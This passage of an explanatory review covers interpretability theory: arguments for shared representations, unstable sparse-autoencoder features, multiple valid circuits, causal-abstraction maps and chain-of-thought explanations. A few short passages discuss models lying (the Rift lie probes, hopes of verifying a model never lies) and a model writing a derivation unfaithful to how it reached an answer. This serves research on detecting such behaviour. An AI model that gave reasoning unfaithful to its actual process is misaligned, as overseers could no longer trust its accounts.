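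For large models, the most doubtful premise is that the network answers all the questions about an input at once. Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to answer one of two questions at a time, with a signal indicating which one. The network formed a separate representation for each question and kept only what that question required, so the researchers could no longer recover the two variables. Alternation alone does not seem to cause the separation, because the network still formed one representation of both variables when they alternated between batches of many straight-line questions and batches of many curved ones.

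A language model resembles both cases. At every position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is like answering many questions at once. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text could take the place of x. But the language of a text also signals which tokens to produce. If a model answers in French words for one domain and in digits for another, the theorem applies to each set of answers separately. Both sets could reveal the same sizes even if the model represented those sizes along different directions in the two domains.

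### Things that occur together

Huh and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), start from the data instead of the tasks. Their argument concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occurred together from pairs put together at random. The network gives each item a vector f and scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors. The best possible scores are

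f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the two items, and P(a,b) is the probability that they occur together. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the pair.

Suppose 10% of scenes contain a beach and 10% contain a parasol, so P(a) = P(b) = 0.1. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, and the logarithm would be ln 1 = 0. If they appear together in 5% of scenes, it is ln(0.05/0.01) = ln 5, about 1.61. If they appear together in only 0.2%, it is ln 0.2, about −1.61. The vectors for beach and parasol therefore have a larger dot product when the two appear together more often than chance would predict.

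Suppose one network learns from pictures and another from descriptions of the same events. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities are the same for both networks, so both should learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. The dot products between a set of vectors determine their arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, so the two networks should arrange the events in the same way. This would explain why vision and language models have measurably similar representations.

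The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description. Captions leave out much of what pictures show, so the probabilities, and therefore the ideal dot products, differ between text and pictures. The argument also describes networks that reach the best possible scores in contrastive learning, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on what the representations would be converging to.

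Even if its premises hold, the argument may not predict sharing within one multilingual model. "Larger" and "plus grande" mean the same thing but mostly appear in different texts. If each occurred in 10% of texts and both in only 0.2%, they would occur together one-fifth as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is −1.61, so training would push their vectors apart. Each phrase would still have similar relations to other words in its own language, so the vectors of the two languages would be arranged similarly but along different directions. The bilingual models with two copies of English showed roughly this pattern. Names, numbers and translated passages occur with both phrases and may bring the languages closer together, but the argument gives no reason to expect the phrases to share a direction.

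### Models with the same outputs

Another argument compares two models that give the same probabilities, however they learned them. A language model computes the probability of token y after text x from a dot product:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

The vector f(x) is the model's final activity after reading the text, and g(y) is a fixed output vector for the token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, if two models of this kind assign identical probabilities, their final activities differ only by a linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and examines what happens when the probabilities are only nearly identical.

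The proof takes a few lines. Choose a reference token y₀. The formula for p gives

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If another model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both models, so the right sides must also be equal. Suppose the vectors have M dimensions. Choose M tokens, and put their differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L and those of the other model into L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every text x, and therefore

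f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The same matrix A works for every text. The last step requires the M differences to be linearly independent, so that L has an inverse. The theorem's full condition, called diversity, also requires the differences between the model's activities on different texts to be linearly independent. A large vocabulary makes it easy to find enough output vectors. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but far fewer dimensions.

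The premise that real models fail to meet is that their probabilities are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical probabilities are not enough if we measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Suppose two image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors place four labels at right angles to one another:

| Direction | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
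|---|---|---|
| 0° | Cat | Cat |
| 90° | Dog | Truck |
| 180° | Truck | Dog |
| 270° | Car | Car |

Each classifier gives a picture a vector in the direction of the correct label. Suppose the dot product with the output vector for that label is 10. The labels at right angles then score 0, and the opposite label scores −10. Both classifiers give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%. They differ only in which wrong labels get the higher probabilities. For a picture of a cat, classifier 1 gives "dog" a higher probability than "truck", and classifier 2 does the reverse. These probabilities are so small that the divergence is only about 0.0005, and it approaches 0 as the output vectors grow longer.

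The representations remain different however long the output vectors become. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Cats and trucks are opposite in classifier 1 but at right angles in classifier 2, so no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found clearly different representations in some trained networks that were about equally good at classifying CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

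They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, so that differences in the probabilities of unlikely labels count too. When two models are close by this measure, their representations must be close to linearly related. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer on average and had more similar representations. This may help explain why similarity between models often increases with size, but the experiments do not establish it for large language models.

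The example with four labels relies on models that are nearly certain of the answer. In ordinary text, several continuations are often plausible, so a good language model has to get more of the probabilities right. That should restrict its final activity more than image classification does, although the theorem still does not guarantee similar representations. The theorem also applies only to models with the same possible outputs, and it covers only their final activity, so two models could match there after using different representations in their middle layers.

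### Agents that can achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the window, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth n is the length of its longest sequence.

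The proof shows how to infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or turn right and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if it opens more than k times. If k is 50, a capable agent turns right, because the door will probably open about 70 times. If k is 90, it turns left. By raising k one step at a time, the researcher finds that the agent's choice changes at about 70, and concludes that the door opens about 70% of the time. The researcher doesn't have to push the door or examine the agent's internal activity.

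An imperfect agent reveals the probabilities less precisely. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The researcher's estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at 10,001. Even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate, the estimate of the probability would be within about 0.02 at the greater depth. However, the error can be large relative to P for rare events, so a limited agent need not have learned about them.

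An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if someone who knew how it would act, given any goal and any history, could calculate approximate transition probabilities. The agent need not have a component that represents these probabilities, or plan with them. An enormous table listing an action for every goal and situation would contain a world model if its actions were good enough, even though no entry would record how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not establish how the agent uses the model.

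The result requires long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about its next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For instance, it can pick the action most likely to open the door without revealing whether that action works 20% or 90% of the time.

The most doubtful premise is that a real agent comes close enough to the best possible success rate on every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed some goals completely, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly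 at random and to environments the agent cannot fully observe. The extended theorem also requires competence at far fewer goals, although their number still grows exponentially with depth.

Even this version fits ordinary text poorly, because the proof needs an agent that can return to the same situation and try again, and a conversation cannot return to its first line. A language model might still meet the conditions in a small environment, such as a text-based game with a fixed map.

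The theorem also covers only new goals within one environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier found that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. An agent can therefore be very general in one domain and still lack the knowledge it would need in another.

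### Why the arguments do not identify a representation

Suppose a model can identify the larger of two things in arithmetic, in a story about suitcases and in French. The four arguments may give reason to expect that its activity contains the relevant sizes, or that another model arranges them similarly. But we cannot infer from these arguments whether the first model has one direction for "larger than" or three, which layers hold these directions, or which components use them.

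The same outputs are compatible with many internal formats. One network might represent food and water as x₁ and x₂, while another represents them as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and converts them back in the next layer. Both could give the same answers to every question. The argument from data statistics also allows many formats, because rotating all the vectors does not change their dot products. Vafidis and colleagues also point out that a network need not explicitly calculate the estimate of x to answer a question about it. Its answers could still contain enough information to reconstruct x.

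To predict which representations a language model has, we would also need to know the hidden variables behind text. Vafidis and colleagues choose these variables themselves, and Richens and colleagues specify the states of the environment in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for text on the web. Adding tasks could change the list, since a network that has to distinguish ripe from unripe fruit needs a variable that a network naming fruits can ignore.

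The arguments also describe a network that is already competent or has reached an ideal solution. They don't determine which possible solution training reaches. In the two artificial languages, networks trained only on addition reached a solution that left the numbers unaligned.

### Towards a theory of training

A theory of the training process could fill part of this gap, and Simon and colleagues argue that one is possible. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branch of physics that describes how forces make objects move. The model's weights correspond to an object's position, and each training update changes them slightly.

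They acknowledge that current understanding is "primitive" and that developers still find most training methods by trial and error. Their optimism rests on five lines of research. Theorists can solve the training of some simple networks exactly, including deep networks without nonlinear steps. Training becomes easier to analyse in extreme cases, such as infinitely wide networks. In large models, simple empirical laws relate performance to quantities such as model size. Researchers are learning to separate the effects of settings, such as the size of each update, from the rest of training. And many networks develop similar behaviour and representations, which suggests that they follow common principles.

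These lines of research support the claim that parts of training follow regular laws, but they are weaker evidence that those laws will explain a particular representation. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to describe internal representations mainly through broad statistical properties, because they think a theory of every detail would be too large to be useful. A successful theory might predict how much a model's representations of two languages overlap without identifying the direction for "larger than" or the neurons that use it, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

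They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. But researchers' best explanations of individual representations, such as the circle of numbers in modular addition, come from small networks. Learning mechanics may therefore explain large models without covering the cases that researchers understand best.

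Proofs about shared representations still cover only simple cases. Shi and colleagues propose a framework that distinguishes rival hypotheses about convergence by how strictly representations must match. Their proofs cover the training of a linear autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input using only linear steps, and the ideal solution of a contrastive model with a finite number of items. Both are far simpler than a transformer that learns from text.

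A theory of training would have to make predictions that the four arguments cannot. For example, it could predict how much translated text a bilingual model needs before it uses the same direction for French and English comparisons. Researchers could then train models with more and less translated text and check whether the directions merge at the predicted amount.

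## Why a mechanism is hard to establish

Even with a good theory of training, researchers would still have to find the steps by which a trained model computes and uses a representation. They usually break the model's activity into features, work out how the features are connected and test the result by intervening on the model. At each stage, several descriptions may fit the model equally well.

### Feature dictionaries change from run to run

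Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine, once using the vectors that detect the features and once using the vectors that write them back into the activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

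By this measure, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small open model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on the sum of the feature strengths agreed with each other more than the newer TopK type did.

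A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well without learning stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity from Google's Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

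This instability affects whether researchers find a common feature. Suppose that a model's activity is u + v when it compares two numbers and u + w when it compares two suitcases in a story, where u stands for "larger than", v for numbers and w for stories. The three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with entries for u, v and w has one feature that is active in both domains. A dictionary with only two entries, along u + v and u + w, reconstructs the activity just as well but has no such feature. If all entries have length 1, the older sparsity penalty is proportional to 2 for the first dictionary and to √2, or about 1.41, for the second. Training with this penalty would therefore favour the second dictionary, which has no separate entry for the common component u.

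Researchers usually reply that the space the features occupy is more stable than the features themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features carry little information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small sets of directions that recur from run to run. In the example, the entries along u + v and u + w have a cosine of 0.5, which shows that they have something in common. Researchers can also intervene along u in both domains without a dictionary, much like the country swaps in Claude, which used no autoencoder. A count of common features, such as the Jaccard index for English and Russian sentences, still depends on the dictionary, so it should be repeated with several dictionaries.

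### Curved features and unexplained activity

Autoencoders describe activity as a sum of straight directions, but some features are curved, such as the circle of numbers in modular addition. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a single circle. As they added dictionary entries, each entry covered a shorter arc, and the training loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of entries. A researcher reading this dictionary would see dozens of separate features instead of one circle. If stories mostly mention small numbers and scientific papers large ones, the two domains could activate different entries even though the model uses the same curve for both.

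Covering curves in this way can also use up entries that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of entries N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

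For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many entries would find only about 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation with one curved feature and many ordinary ones, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The other 97 million entries all represented the curved feature.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows α or β for them. Michaud and colleagues also tested artificial curved features that varied in strength, so that the points lay at different distances from the centre, and found that extra entries soon stopped helping. If features in language models have this form, the problem may be minor.

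Dictionaries also leave some activity unexplained. In the four models that Ognev and colleagues studied, separately trained autoencoders missed about 17% of the variation in activity. The remainder may contain very rare features, or structure that a sum of directions cannot describe. It could greatly affect the model's answers, as the small J-space part of Claude's activity does.

### Two circuits for one function

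A circuit is a part of the network that performs a task, together with an account of what each component computes. Even when the features are simple and known, more than one circuit can pass the same tests. For example, XOR (exclusive or) is a function of two inputs, a and b, that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One circuit for XOR computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and outputs 1 if either is true.

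The following network, built by hand, contains both sets of intermediate results. It has three neurons in its first layer and two in its second:

| a | b | Layer 1: a or b | Layer 1: a and b | Layer 1: copy of a | Layer 2: a but not b | Layer 2: b but not a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
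| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron for "a but not b" is 1 when the copy of a is 1 and "a and b" is 0. The neuron for "b but not a" is 1 when "a or b" is 1 and the other two neurons in the first layer are 0.

A researcher could test the first circuit by running the network with both inputs at 1 and replacing the value of "a and b" with 0, taken from a run with a = 1 and b = 0. If the circuit is correct, the output should change from 0 to 1. It does, because "a but not b" switches on. The researcher could test the second circuit by running the network with a = 1 and b = 0 and setting "a but not b" to 0. The output changes from 1 to 0, as predicted. Both circuits pass every possible swap of this kind, as long as the researcher swaps the copy of a together with "a or b". The tests confirm that the steps in each circuit take place, but cannot rule out steps that the circuit leaves out.

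Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 parts that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

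Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

These networks are an extreme case because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible may also describe different stages of one computation, as the two circuits in the hand-built network do. Training a network on several logical functions at once significantly reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions, so a model that performs many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

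Comparing one circuit from each domain can therefore make the mechanisms look more or less alike than they are. If many circuits for comparing numbers and many for comparing suitcases pass the tests, a search may return two that overlap or two that don't, depending on the method. Researchers would need to know how much the overlap varies among the valid circuits before drawing a conclusion from one pair.

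### When the map does the work

In a large model, an algorithm's intermediate result rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore train a map φ that converts the model's activity h into new coordinates, where the result should occupy a few fixed positions. They replace the numbers at these positions with those from another run, then convert the coordinates back with the inverse map φ⁻¹. If the model's answers change as the algorithm's would, they take this as evidence that the model implements the algorithm. The theory behind this approach is called causal abstraction.

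Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, a suitable map exists for every algorithm that solves the task, so such evidence cannot show which algorithm the network uses. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activity that produces it. It also assumes that there are countably many inputs and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

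The activity still contains the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and produce activity that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network does on its own.

Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can also find such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm's one intermediate result is whether the giver was named first or second. Swapping this result should change the answer to the other name. With a flexible nonlinear map, swaps in Pythia models had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

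### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activity but cannot perform complicated calculations. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's ability during training. This fits with linear maps detecting something the model has learned. But they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so even linear maps may have contributed part of the match.

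Restricting the maps to linear ones is justified only if models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing an algorithm's variable nonlinearly. Some small recurrent networks do. The lack of examples in large models is weak evidence that they store information linearly, because researchers have mostly looked with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear encoding of some concepts strong. If they are right, linear maps will miss some real mechanisms.

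Researchers using linear maps can also find mechanisms that are not there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of these maps connect unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this error but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

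*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that a map can match a network to an algorithm under corresponding interventions without showing which part of the network represents which variable. A stricter definition assigns each variable a separate block of the network. This helps locate the variables, but the two circuits for XOR satisfy even this definition, since each can assign its variables to separate neurons.

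### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on different ones. The nonlinear map trained by Sutter and colleagues passed a test on new sentences containing names it had seen in training, but it no longer matched the algorithm well when the sentences contained other names. Whether a test exposes memorisation therefore depends on how its inputs differ from the training examples.

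A new domain is a particularly demanding test of this kind. If researchers fit a map for "larger than" only on numbers and it also works for suitcases, memorised answers can hardly explain its success.

### Comparing explanations without stating them

Researchers may be able to establish that two models work the same way without first describing how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they create variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a model's activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other model.

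In each of n rounds, they make this comparison once from the side of each model and add 1 to a total s whenever the variant is at least as similar as the other model. Their score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a model's variants are generally no more similar to it than the other model is, the variant is more similar in about half the comparisons. The total s is then close to n, and the score is close to 1. If the variants are always more similar, s is 2n and the score is 0.

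Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers they had written to run known algorithms. Each transformer checked whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted the numbers. Different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

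They then used sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one of the same family. But to make the variants for this test, Sun and Toneva relied on the published circuits to know which components they could change. If several circuits are valid, the choice between them could affect the score.

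The method can also compare two tasks in one model, which is closer to the question of sharing across domains. In GPT-2, Sun and Toneva compared predicting the next token with naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. This suggests that the tasks share some steps when grammar matters, but the true answer is unknown, whereas it was known for the hand-written algorithms. Even a high score would not show what the shared steps are.

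### What a component does

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with research on songbirds. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbed other regions, so its effect did not show what the silenced region itself contributed.

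When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss within the same run, and the amount of this repair differs between inputs. A component that a model uses equally in arithmetic and in French might therefore seem important only in arithmetic, because later layers compensate better in French.

Experiments on mice suggest a way to deal with backup components. While a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of a motor area show matching activity. The activity quickly recovered after researchers briefly silenced one half, but not after they silenced both. This showed that each half could restore the other. In a language model, researchers could similarly remove the suspected component and its possible backups, separately and then together, in each domain. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also recommend predicting in advance which later quantities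 should change if the component has its supposed function, and which should not.

### Attribution graphs cover one prompt

Attribution graphs don't require researchers to guess an algorithm beforehand, but each graph describes only one prompt. The graph that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin does not show whether Claude takes the same steps when the question is in French, or when it has to go from a river to a country to a language. Checking this requires a second graph, and Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. If success were independent between two domains, both graphs would be informative for about one pair of prompts in sixteen. The true share is probably higher, because a question that is easy to trace in English may also be easy to trace in French.

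Two graphs may also contain the same features while the domains differ in the error nodes, which represent the part of Claude's activity that the replacement network fails to reproduce. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moved from "Dallas" to a later token but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

Researchers can make graphs for many matching prompts in both domains and look for connections that recur. They can then block a recurring connection in the original model and check whether answers in both domains change. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions in Claude are good evidence for particular features, but weaker evidence for the complete sequence of steps.

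### A chain of thought as an explanation

The steps that a reasoning model writes out are much easier to read than graphs. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's written reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of problems. Each problem required either calculating a medical value from a patient's notes or finding the rule behind five examples. Before the test, another model removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning.

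Without written reasoning, the models agreed on 25% of the medical problems. When they were all given the same reasoning text, they agreed on up to 66%. On the other problems, agreement rose from 54% to 62% when the models received a text assembled from several models' sentences. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 43% of the medical problems with its own reasoning, but only 24% with the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model improved from 14% to 34% when it received QwQ-32B's reasoning.

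The models clearly use the text, but they may need little reasoning of their own to do so, even when the final answer has been removed. If the text gives a patient's weight and height and the formula for body mass index, any model that can do the arithmetic will reach the same number.

More importantly, a text can lead other models to an answer without describing how the first model found it. A model might recognise a familiar problem, recall the answer and then write a derivation that others could follow. The derivation would pass the test of Pal and colleagues, who distinguish this test from the question of whether the text is faithful to the model's internal process. Agreement can also improve without the explanations becoming more correct. Reinforcement learning on the medical problems raised agreement for a small DeepSeek model's texts from 11% to 39%, while the accuracy of the models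 that read them stayed at about 30%.

The steps a model writes out can be part of the mechanism. This may be the case when Claude writes out a solution and depends less on the J-space. But the text doesn't show which components use the written results or how they produce the next step. Researchers could test a written step by swapping the matching internal representation while the model is reasoning. If the text describes a step the model relies on, the later text and the answer should both change to match the swap.

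### How much of a mechanism is enough

Researchers disagree about whether they need a complete mechanism. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach to interpretability, which aims for complete understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which focuses on useful interventions for particular safety tasks. Méloux and colleagues set out the pragmatic argument that an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls behaviour, even if other explanations can do the same. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

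Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can change behaviour through a "dormant" pathway, which the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that researchers can still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the model. They can both be right, because a dormant pathway is enough for steering a model but is not evidence that the model represents "larger than" in the same way in French and in arithmetic when nobody intervenes.

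The case for the ambitious approach is stronger when researchers want to rule something out. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers verify that the model will never lie. An incomplete list cannot support that claim, because the relevant feature may be missing. Paulo and Belrose's results make it doubtful that an autoencoder can provide a full list, and they recommend treating its features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity.

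Hu, Jiang and colleagues take a position between the two and suggest looking for the level of description at which an explanation remains stable. Some studies of language models have found that the algorithm for a task stays much the same over training and across model sizes, while the components that carry it out change. In such cases, researchers could identify the algorithm with some confidence without settling on a unique circuit. This will not always work, since even the algorithm was ambiguous in the XOR networks.

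How complete an account has to be therefore depends on what researchers want to conclude from it. To establish that a model uses a common representation of "larger than" for numbers and suitcases, they would need matching effects in both domains and evidence that the intervention follows a pathway the model normally uses, but they would not need to explain every neuron. To establish that the model has no other way to compare suitcases, they would need a much fuller account. In the hand-built XOR network, either circuit is enough to control the output, but only the second lets researchers predict that if the neuron for "b but not a" stops working, the network will get just one case wrong, a = 0 and b = 1.

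## Predicting behaviour in a new domain from internal evidence

Researchers can also judge internal evidence by the predictions it allows. If a direction they found in number problems stands for "larger than" in general, they should be able to use it to predict how the model will compare the sizes of suitcases, even if they don't know every step of the model's computation. Such predictions would be useful because developers cannot test a model in every domain where people will use it.

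### What makes a forecast a fair test

In a fair test, researchers make the forecast before they see the result, and they don't use data from the new domain to fit their method. The forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as one based only on how similar the texts in the two domains are, because otherwise the internal activity may have added nothing.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds a baseline of this kind for probes that read whether a statement is true. It trains a classifier on the words and short phrases of the statements alone, then tests it unchanged on another set of statements. The comparison is with probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for two Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct answers:

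| Training statements | Test statements | Words alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The classifier in the first row gets every answer wrong, probably because it has learned to label sentences that begin with a large number as true. That rule gives the right answer for "ninety is larger than fifty" but the wrong one for "ninety is smaller than fifty". The probe for the smaller model makes nearly the same mistake. The probe for the larger model scores 0.55, which is close to chance but far above what the wording alone would give.

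Training on both relations removes this shortcut, because the order of the numbers alone no longer predicts whether a statement is true. The probes then carry over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, where the wording does not help predict the truth.

A probe that works on a held-out subject may be relying on some other feature of the prompts that stays the same across subjects. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to separate lies from honest answers about one subject (geography, science or history, with 12 facts each), and each probe separated them perfectly in the other two. But every lie followed the same role-play instruction, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* notes that the probes may have recognised the prompt template rather than the lie.

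### A score that predicts the effects of fine-tuning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict which subjects fine-tuning would affect before doing any fine-tuning. Their transferability score assumes that worked examples in a prompt change a model's activity much as training on them would.

They first give the model questions from the planned training set, once alone and once after two solved problems from the same set. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity into features, and they select the 100 features whose strength changes most on average. Call this set D. They then measure how much each target domain involves these features. One version of the score adds up their strengths on the domain's questions:

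S_act = average over questions x of Σ hⱼ(x), for j in D

Here hⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on question x. The other version puts five solved problems from the target domain before each question and measures how much the features change:

S_ICL = average over questions x of Σ [hⱼ(examples, x) − hⱼ(x)]², for j in D

Suppose D contained only two features, one for equations and one for units of measurement. If their average strengths were 3 and 2 on engineering questions but 0.2 and 0.1 on law questions, S_act would be 5 for engineering and 0.3 for law. Fine-tuning should then affect engineering much more than law.

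To test the score, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with full solutions. They compared the models' accuracy before and after on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subject areas. The table gives the correlation between the score and the size of the change in accuracy:

| Model | S_act | S_ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
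| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The assumption behind the score also held fairly well. In Qwen, 57 of the 100 features that changed most with examples in the prompt were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. S_ICL had a correlation of 0.77 when the training data was on programming instead of mathematics, and 0.71 when it was on health.

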